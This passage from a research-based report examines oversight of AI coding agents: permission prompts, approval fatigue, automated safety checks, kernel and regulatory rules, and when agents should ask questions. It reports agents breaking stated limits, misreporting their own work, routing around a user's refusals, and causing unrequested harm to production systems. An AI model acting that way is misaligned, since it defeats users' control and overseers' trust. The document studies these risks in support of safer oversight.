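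The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but not writing software, so these duties would normally not apply to the shop's payment agent. If developers use a coding agent to build a program that ranks job applicants, the duties apply to that program, and its technical documentation must describe how they developed it, including any relevant use of outside tools. The list also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a company that used AI to score its developers from their agent logs could be operating a high-risk system.

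The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's security, with no separate rules for code written by AI. The manufacturer must assess the risks, take care when including third-party components, and keep a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The law doesn't require a log of the agent's session, but a good log of its actions would help a company find out quickly how the flaw got in.

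In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A in 2024 as voluntary guidance. It mainly covers how to develop AI models securely and build them into other software, although Code.mil describes it as guidance on AI-generated code. It does not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, on the grounds that teams should check all code for security flaws before using it.

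A draft Defense Department instruction, DoDI 8430.AA, deals more directly with AI development tools. As Code.mil describes it, the draft introduces an AI bill of materials, a record of the AI models, training data and behavioural instructions used in developing software. The record would also cover AI-generated tests, configurations and documentation. Tracking would start when the AI produces something, even if the team works on a less sensitive network than the one where the software will run. The draft is not yet binding, but Code.mil advises teams to start keeping these records now.

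Code.mil's *AI Development Tool Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, so far only an outline, lists further details to track, including prompt templates, how the vendor updates the tool, what code the tool sends to the model and how long the vendor keeps that code. The shop could easily record its prompt templates but would struggle to document the training data, because companies that sell access to models often disclose little about it. The shop would also still need an action log, because an AI bill of materials would show which model and instructions it used, but not that an agent had opened the file with the payment key.

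### How the Linux kernel changed its rule

Projects can set their own rules for contributors. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, decide which proposed changes to accept. In 2025 they agreed that a person must be accountable for every proposed change and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The written policy arrived with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

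Contributors to Linux add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. At first the policy also asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version.

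The second requirement didn't last. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the names with "LLM" (large language model), arguing that they gave software companies free advertising and added little information. In the same discussion, Jori Koolstra argued that reviewers need to know what the AI did more than whether someone used it. Vlastimil Babka, whose reply appears in Stoakes (2026), in *Re*, objected that nobody could enforce disclosure because contributors can deny using AI.

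The shorter form was in the policy by August, and in October the maintainers decided to drop the line altogether, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called this a proposal the next day, but by early November the line was gone from the Linux kernel documentation. Agents are still banned from signing off. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must also state what it couldn't build, test or reproduce, and a person must send the report.

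Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and they want that explanation in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to a passage from the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, as it stood in June 2026, suggested including the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the parts affected and how the contributor tested the result. These details are far more useful to a reviewer than a line that reads "LLM". But the cover letter is separate from the individual commits, so someone who runs `git blame` years later may have to search the email archive to find it.

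LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a particular defect. That would make the quality of AI-written code harder to study, though the old line was only as reliable as the contributors who added it. LPAR also argues that mixing unlabelled AI code into the kernel will make its licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated material has no copyright. This seems too strong, since people would still hold copyright in the parts they wrote, though it could become harder to prove which parts those are.

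### Who answers when something goes wrong?

The kernel's policy places full responsibility on the person who submits the code. Code.mil places it on the person who reviews and approves AI-generated work. These are the same person when a developer checks an agent's work and submits it herself, but they can be different people when a colleague gives the approval. Under the rules that Bhave and colleagues follow, the author answers for the content of the change, and the independent reviewer is responsible for deciding whether to accept it.

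Sharing accountability between the person who gave the agent its task and the reviewer seems best for most teams. If only one of them is accountable, the other has less reason to check the agent's work closely.

None of these rules quite fits the payment agent's change to the live system. The colleague who approved the "please wait" message saw two lines of code and couldn't have known about the new limit. Holding him accountable for it would be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next such change. The developer should answer for the task she gave and for any action she approved. If a permission setting let the change through without asking her, whoever chose that setting should answer for that choice. The shop can make this workable by naming an owner for each permission and showing reviewers a list of the agent's actions outside the repository along with the diff.

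## Do people check the actions they approve?

Holding a developer responsible for every action she approves is fair only if she could judge each one at the time. Suppose she has asked the agent in her editor to speed up an online shop's tests. Over the past hour, it has asked for permission forty times, each time for something harmless. Now it asks to run `python3 reset_data.py`, a script that empties a database before the tests run. The database is chosen in a settings file and is normally a test database of invented orders, but yesterday a colleague investigating a complaint switched the setting to the live database. If she approves the command, the shop will lose its customers' orders.

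### What a permission prompt shows

When an agent's permission settings leave a decision to the developer, the harness shows her a prompt and waits for an answer. GitHub says its command-line agent asks for approval of shell commands because they can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files and installing software.

In VS Code, the approval prompt shows the tool and its inputs. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* advises developers to look at the command, file or destination before choosing Allow Once or Skip. In Copilot sessions, they can't correct a command inside the prompt, so they have to skip it and tell the agent what to do differently.

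A developer can also approve commands in advance. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, she can approve a command for the rest of the session or permanently, and the approval can cover either the exact command or every command that begins the same way. Approving `npm run build`, for example, can also cover that command with options added. This reduces interruptions, but she no longer sees the options the agent adds.

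To answer the request about `reset_data.py` well, she needs to know what the script does, which database it will empty, whether the task requires it, and whether the shop could restore the data. The prompt gives her only the script's name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem with `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In 105 of the 290 reports that it analysed, the user's review was part of the problem. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. (Some reports involved both.)

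She could open the script and the settings file to find out. That might take two minutes, which would be worthwhile here, but doing the same for each of the forty earlier prompts would have taken 80 minutes.

### What developers say about their own checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

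These answers may overstate how careful respondents are. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

Their rules of thumb are sensible. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to let an agent read something than change it. But these rules work only when a dangerous request looks dangerous. For example, `python3 reset_data.py` doesn't mention deletion, and it fits a task about tests.

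Wu and colleagues asked whether developers who are careful with code are also careful with the actions they approve. They recruited people through LinkedIn and referrals, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers or failed attention checks, 251 because the person finished a 20-to-30-minute survey in under 13 minutes, and seven after reading suspicious responses by hand. Strict screening makes sense now that bots can fill in surveys, though it may have removed some people who answer quickly. All 251 fast responses came from LinkedIn and referrals, so it is reassuring that the main results pointed the same way among the Prolific respondents.

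The survey asked how often people approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the others, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

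Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer checks or more safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. These links were weak to moderate, and some may reflect a general willingness to trust agents. Autonomy was unrelated to the use of safeguards in all 110 pairs they tested.

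Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who knew of none. The odds were about three times as high in the first group. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts, but the odds were still 2.8 times as high after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or halt operations, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

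One habit did go with more care. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or proprietary data
- changing production systems or the way the team releases software
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That is plausible for a change to a settings file, but a diff can't show what `reset_data.py` will delete. The researchers also tested 76 combinations of review habits and action types and found only six clear links. One of these pointed the other way, as developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review. Inspecting diffs is therefore a promising lead, but it would be premature to train people in it as a remedy.

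Approving without close review is sometimes reasonable, since many commands are familiar and harmless. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own habits and didn't ask which actions they had approved in advance through their settings, so it doesn't show how many dangerous actions they let through.

### One dangerous command in each session

Before changing the default settings of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic measured whether people check the actions they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded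 whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic compared this with its automated check, in which a second model reviews an action before it runs and blocks it if it seems destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

As prompts accumulated, people refused fewer of the dangerous commands, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

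Fatigue can't explain most of the failures either, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. Fewer prompts would help, but on these figures people would still miss far more dangerous commands than the automated check.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or whether everyone is careful now and then. A team could put its careful people in charge of approvals only in the first case.

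### What a person adds to the automated check

A team might want to require approval from both the person and the check before an action goes ahead. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The testers refused 143 commands in total, so both must have blocked 137. That leaves 110 that neither stopped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
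|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With the check alone, the team would stop 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. With both, it would stop 943:

(137 + 800 + 6) / 1,053 = 943 / 1,053 = 89.6%

Having a person approve every command in addition to the check would have stopped about one more dangerous command in every 175, and that person would have had to answer every prompt in all the sessions. Where a person is already approving commands, adding the check raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 13.6% to 89.6%.

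People contributed even less than their 13.6% refusal rate suggests. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so people and the check were poor backups for each other.

### How far the experiment reaches

The most important limit is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had little to lose in a practice environment, whereas the shop's developer would lose her customers' orders. The developer would also know that her team has a live database and roughly where its settings are kept. Both differences suggest that developers at work would do better than 13.6%. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. To match the check, developers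 at work would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

It is also unclear how well the testers could understand a terminal command. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption, as reproduced by the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2026), calls them developers. A professional website tester may never have used a terminal.

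The experiment also measured only one kind of error, the approval of dangerous commands. A check that refused everything would block all of them and be useless, so a full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each side refused. Anthropic doesn't give that figure for these sessions. It reports that at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automated check, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal. This suggests that the check doesn't constantly interrupt work, but it doesn't show how many of those refusals were right.

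Anthropic sells the product and paid for the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. Willison accepts the main conclusion and writes that "Confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that the check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Why people did better in another experiment

People can be much better at checking actions under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group, which had to approve or refuse each action, blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

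Yan's participants saw a plain-language description that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved. They needed no technical knowledge to understand "buy a lounge pass", and they had only 18 prompts to answer. Because 7 of the 18 were out of place, they also had good reason to keep checking, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. Comparing the experiments shows that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention, but they differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

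Even with clear descriptions, people in this group approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these were harmless or even helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people allowed. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, and about 35% let it read private messages it didn't need.

Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. A second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people still approved 67% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task. The groups aren't fully comparable, because people in the second group saw a prompt only if their own rule called for one. Setting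 the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's study can't confirm this.

A third group had an automated check that let 8 routine actions through and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went beyond the task. People approved those 7 actions 46% of the time. A check that refers difficult cases to a person therefore stops those actions only if the person rejects them. Similarly, Anthropic's 89% counts the commands that its check would block at first, but the agent may then ask the user to approve the blocked action, and the user may say yes.

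### What users approve in their own work

Anthropic's usage records are consistent with people approving actions without checking them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands are probably safe and right to approve. Comparing it with the rate for plans gives stronger evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

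Rejecting a plan is also easier. In Claude Code, the agent stays in planning mode while the user says what to change, so many rejections may be ordinary requests for revision, unrelated to safety. But developers are also well placed to judge a plan, because it is written in terms of what they want and they see one plan where they might see fifty commands. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests the same. When developers step in while an agent is working, 65% do so because it has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

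Many users skip some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any command that starts with a programming language's name, such as `python`. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything and then run it. With such a rule, `python3 reset_data.py` would have run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

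Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval.

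These users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Developers who repair live systems, for example, may prefer manual approval because their work is riskier, and serious damage would be more likely in their sessions no matter who approved the actions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it concerns real work and supports the same conclusion.

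### Automatic approval becomes the default

Until recently, Claude Code left these decisions to the user by default. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that every file edit and shell command needed approval by default, and introduced the automated check as an optional preview. On 14 August, the check became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). According to Anthropic's documentation, it has since become the starting mode on every plan for recent versions used in a terminal or VS Code. Users who had chosen another default can keep it, and administrators can turn the automatic mode off.

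With the new default, the agent no longer stops for routine actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do it or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the developer to approve each action. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the developer may have fewer chances to correct its understanding of the task as well as its commands.

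The effect of switching to the automatic mode depends on what the developer did before. If she read every prompt, she gives up decisions she was actually making. If she had allowed all Python commands, she gains protection, because the automatic mode doesn't apply rules that broad. A developer who approved everything without reading mainly loses the appearance of control. The evidence suggests that such developers are common, so the new default is probably safer for the average user.

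It also shifts decisions on most individual actions from people to a model, within limits set by Anthropic and the user's organisation. An audit log therefore has to distinguish the automated check's approvals from a person's.

Other companies have been more cautious. In VS Code, Copilot sessions normally start with manual permissions, though common read-only commands run without a prompt. Microsoft also offers an optional setting in which a model reviews each action, and the user decides on any that the model doesn't approve. Codex's default in VS Code depends more on where an action takes effect. The agent can edit the project and run routine commands, but it asks before using the internet or anything outside the project.

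Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control. Under Anthropic's new default, more people rely on an automated reviewer. As a middle course, software could handle routine actions and leave people a few decisions they can understand.

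### Which actions should still wait for a person?

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its documentation warns that the automatic mode "does not guarantee safety". The advice is sensible because the possible damage is large and such changes are rare enough to check properly. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but a tester on his fiftieth prompt is in a very different position from a developer who has set aside time to check a change to her own company's payment system. Nobody has measured how well that developer would do.

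A sandbox would be the shop's best protection against `reset_data.py`, because it works as well on the forty-first prompt as on the first. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which is reasonable if the environment really is isolated.

Some tasks need access to live systems, and for these the shop can write a rule that always requires a person's approval. Claude Code still prompts for approval under such a rule when automatic mode is on. The shop could use one for any command that changes its live payment settings, and leave test runs and file searches to the automated check.

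A refusal should also be clear about what it rules out. After one of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. If the shop's developer refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords, she may be ruling out only that file or any action that requires a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify which they mean and stop treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want.

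Wu and colleagues also suggest that the approval prompt show which files or resources an action will affect and how, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that it show whether the user can undo the action. Neither group has tested whether these changes lead to better decisions, and a harness can't always predict what a script will do. When it can, the prompt could replace `python3 reset_data.py` with "Delete all 48,000 orders from the live database. Last backup: nine days ago."

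## When does a person's involvement improve an agent's work?

A developer can do more than approve an agent's commands one by one. She can also explain what she wants, split a task into steps, answer the agent's questions or correct it partway through. Suppose the online shop decides to offer gift wrapping, and the request says only "Add gift wrapping for 4 dollars." The code doesn't show whether the 4 dollars covers each item or the whole order. The developer knows because she was at the meeting where the shop's owner decided, so a minute of her time could keep the agent from building the wrong thing.

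### Step by step or all at once

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues, in projects they had contributed to before. Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others divided it into smaller tasks and checked each result before asking for the next. Those who worked step by step resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied enough with the code to submit it. Working step by step took an average of 11 prompts per issue, compared with 7 for handing over the whole issue.

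The developers chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the gap. Someone who can divide an issue into sensible steps may already understand it better. The sample is also small, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind today's models.

Other results from the same sessions suggest how the developers helped. They resolved 14 of the 22 issues in which they told the agent something it couldn't have learned from the issue or the test output, such as a convention of the project. Without such information, they resolved 2 of 7. Developers who wrote some of the code themselves also did better, resolving 11 of 14 issues, compared with 5 of 15 for those who didn't, though this may be partly because people only bother to touch up code that is nearly right. Testing and debugging by hand made no visible difference, so effort alone doesn't seem to have helped.

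### When the more autonomous tool did better

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands on its own. Each student did one type of task with both tools, either fixing a bug, adding a feature, or collecting and analysing data from the web.

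The students solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of the student's own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's own working time, the total was about 28 minutes, similar to the total with Copilot. Much of the saving came from the agent installing the right software and running the code without being asked, which the students had to do themselves with Copilot.

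The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Chen and colleagues compared a tool that can act with one that mostly can't, while Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of directing the same agent. The students were also new to the code, so they had little to tell the agent, whereas the Microsoft developers knew their projects. Together, the results most likely mean that developers should leave chores to the agent and spend their time on work that needs knowledge the agent lacks.

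Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides less direct evidence from a much larger sample, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A model also rated how well each user understood the task. When the work was similar in kind and estimated value, novices reached verified success, meaning a good result backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. Users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%.

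Knowing the problem seems to have mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. However, models rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when the session goes well.

Leaving the work to an agent has another drawback that doesn't show up in the first result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code, the other a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the agent group scored only slightly higher,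 despite starting from better code. Students who pasted in the instructions as their prompt, or accepted edits automatically, tended to understand their code least. A developer who understands less of the gift-wrapping code will have less to contribute the next time the agent needs help with it.

### What stronger models changed

Many of the corrections people made in 2025 compensated for agents' lack of skill, and the need for such corrections is shrinking. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into tests with simulated users and found that more capable agents needed much less correction. At Anthropic, staff interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

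A better model still can't know what nobody has told it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, each of which had paid at least 4,000 dollars. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model that had the full requirements. Then it had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, with 67% of its programs passing every test. For two of the lowest-scoring models, the researchers also varied how much information the agent could get:

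| What the agent had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 43 points, about 62% of the 69-point gap between working from the incomplete request and working from the complete requirements. These figures probably overstate how much asking helps in ordinary work. The tests depended on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output, so an agent that guessed differently could fail even if its software was useful. The simulated client was also always available and knew every answer. Still, the gains of 43 and 34 points were both larger than the 28-point gap between the best and worst of the nine models.

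The timing of the information also matters. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user started with a vague request and gradually revealed the rest. The agents recovered most of the user's goals, but as feedback built up they forgot earlier requirements and introduced faults. So the shop's developer would do better to mention the per-item price, the tax and the receipt in her first message than to correct them one at a time.

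Real sessions show a similar change in what goes wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when the developer objected to something the agent had done. These objections became less common overall, but a growing share involved agents that broke a stated limit or reported their own work inaccurately. A developer who reads only the agent's closing summary could easily miss both.

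*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) compared levels of involvement in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 41% of sessions, which the researchers call vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer committed. In 34%, the person and the agent each wrote some of the committed code.

| Who wrote the committed code | Typical AI cost per 100 lines | Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines |
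|---|---|---|
| The developer | $1.33 | 0.12 |
| Both | $0.92 | 0.15 |
| Almost all the agent | $2.71 | 0.47 |

The cost comparison makes collaboration look cheaper than it is, because lines that a person types by hand add nothing to the AI fees. The difference in security flaws is more worrying, but it doesn't prove that a person's involvement prevented flaws. People may let agents write all the code in quick prototypes, where they care less about security. Some of the flaws may also be harmless, since an automated scanner counted them.

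### When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent that asked about every detail would be useless, so it needs some way to choose. A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of guessing wrong is greater than the cost of asking:

chance of a wrong assumption × cost of undoing it > cost of the interruption

Suppose the gift-wrapping agent assumes that the 4 dollars covers the whole order. If the assumption is wrong, someone will need 120 minutes to change the prices, receipts and tests. A question would interrupt the developer for 5 minutes. If the chance of a wrong assumption is 10%, guessing leads to 12 minutes of rework on average (0.10 × 120), so the agent should ask. If the chance is 2%, the average is only 2.4 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is 5/120, or about 4%.

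Now suppose the agent is about to email 40,000 customers to announce the new service, and there is a 2% chance that the developer wanted only a draft. Nobody can unsend the emails. If answering complaints after a mistake would take 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, going ahead without asking would add 240 minutes of work on average. Taking 5 minutes to ask would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were only 1 in 2,400. Some losses, such as losing the only copy of the shop's orders, are so large that the agent should always ask first, however confident it is.

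Mistakes also take longer to undo as the agent works. Changing the wrapping price takes no time before the agent has written any code, but two hours once three other files depend on it. The agent therefore has good reason to ask questions at the start, and to ask several together. If it has made five separate assumptions, each with a 2% chance of wasting 120 minutes, none justifies interrupting the developer on its own. But a single message covering all five would save 12 minutes on average, and the developer might answer it in 8. Reviewing a plan works in much the same way.

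If the developer is asleep, a question could stop the work for eight hours. For a change that is easy to undo, the agent can proceed with the most likely interpretation and state its assumption at the top of the pull request. It shouldn't do this with the emails.

The rule assumes that the person's answer removes the risk, but often it doesn't. If she catches only some of the mistakes, the benefit of asking shrinks in proportion. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking about the 10% risk would save 1.6 minutes instead of 12, which isn't worth a 5-minute interruption. Clicking "approve" takes far less than 5 minutes, but people who click that quickly probably catch even fewer mistakes. The developer would almost certainly answer the question about the wrapping price correctly, because it is about what the shop wants. Agents should therefore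 save their questions for things that people know. Asking is still worthwhile before an irreversible action that people judge badly, but most of the risk remains, so the shop also needs a backup or a sandbox.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

To follow this rule, an agent has to notice that it is making an assumption and estimate how likely that assumption is to be wrong. Models have differed widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 simulated office tasks each. The tasks lacked important information, and the models had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, by which time a wrong assumption can already have led to work that has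 to be redone. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Asking more often isn't necessarily better. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both precision, the share of their questions that were useful, and recall, the share of the missing facts that they asked about:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task lacks four facts. An agent that asks 20 questions and uncovers all four has 20% precision and 100% recall, for a low score of 0.33. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest has 100% precision and 25% recall, for a score of 0.40, which is also low. In the tests, leading models did far worse when they had to decide whether to ask than when they had all the information from the start. Some were confident in a wrong belief, some noticed that they were uncertain but still made the mistake, and some asked questions too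 broad to help. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for good questions during training, it asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in an area where it hadn't trained.

Evidence from everyday use is mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

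Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification much less often than Anthropic reported, in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46%. The gap with Anthropic's figures surprised the researchers, and they don't explain it. Their users are early adopters who work in public, and the two research teams may also have counted questions differently. Either way, users corrected the agent far more often than it asked them anything, which suggests that it should ask more.

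### What companies tell their models to do

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 to put faithfulness to people's intentions first, treating their instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they want. Where the instructions don't cover something, the model should use its judgment, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. For the gift wrapping, good judgment might mean checking how the shop charges for other extras and asking only if that doesn't answer the question.

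Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, deals more directly with rules that block a task. It requires a model to fail the task rather than work around a rule, and it ranks human control above finishing the work. Suppose the gift-wrapping agent needs to read the price list but its account doesn't have access. Under the draft, it would have to stop rather than use a password it had found in a settings file, even if the developer would probably have agreed. She would lose some time, but that seems justified, because an agent that breaks rules whenever it expects approval makes every other limit less reliable. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

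### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their Claude Code sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

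Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which seems to be where they add most. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers step in mainly because the agent has misunderstood the task or taken the wrong approach. But some of the increase may occur only because users who have turned approval off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And the figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments or missed others that mattered more.

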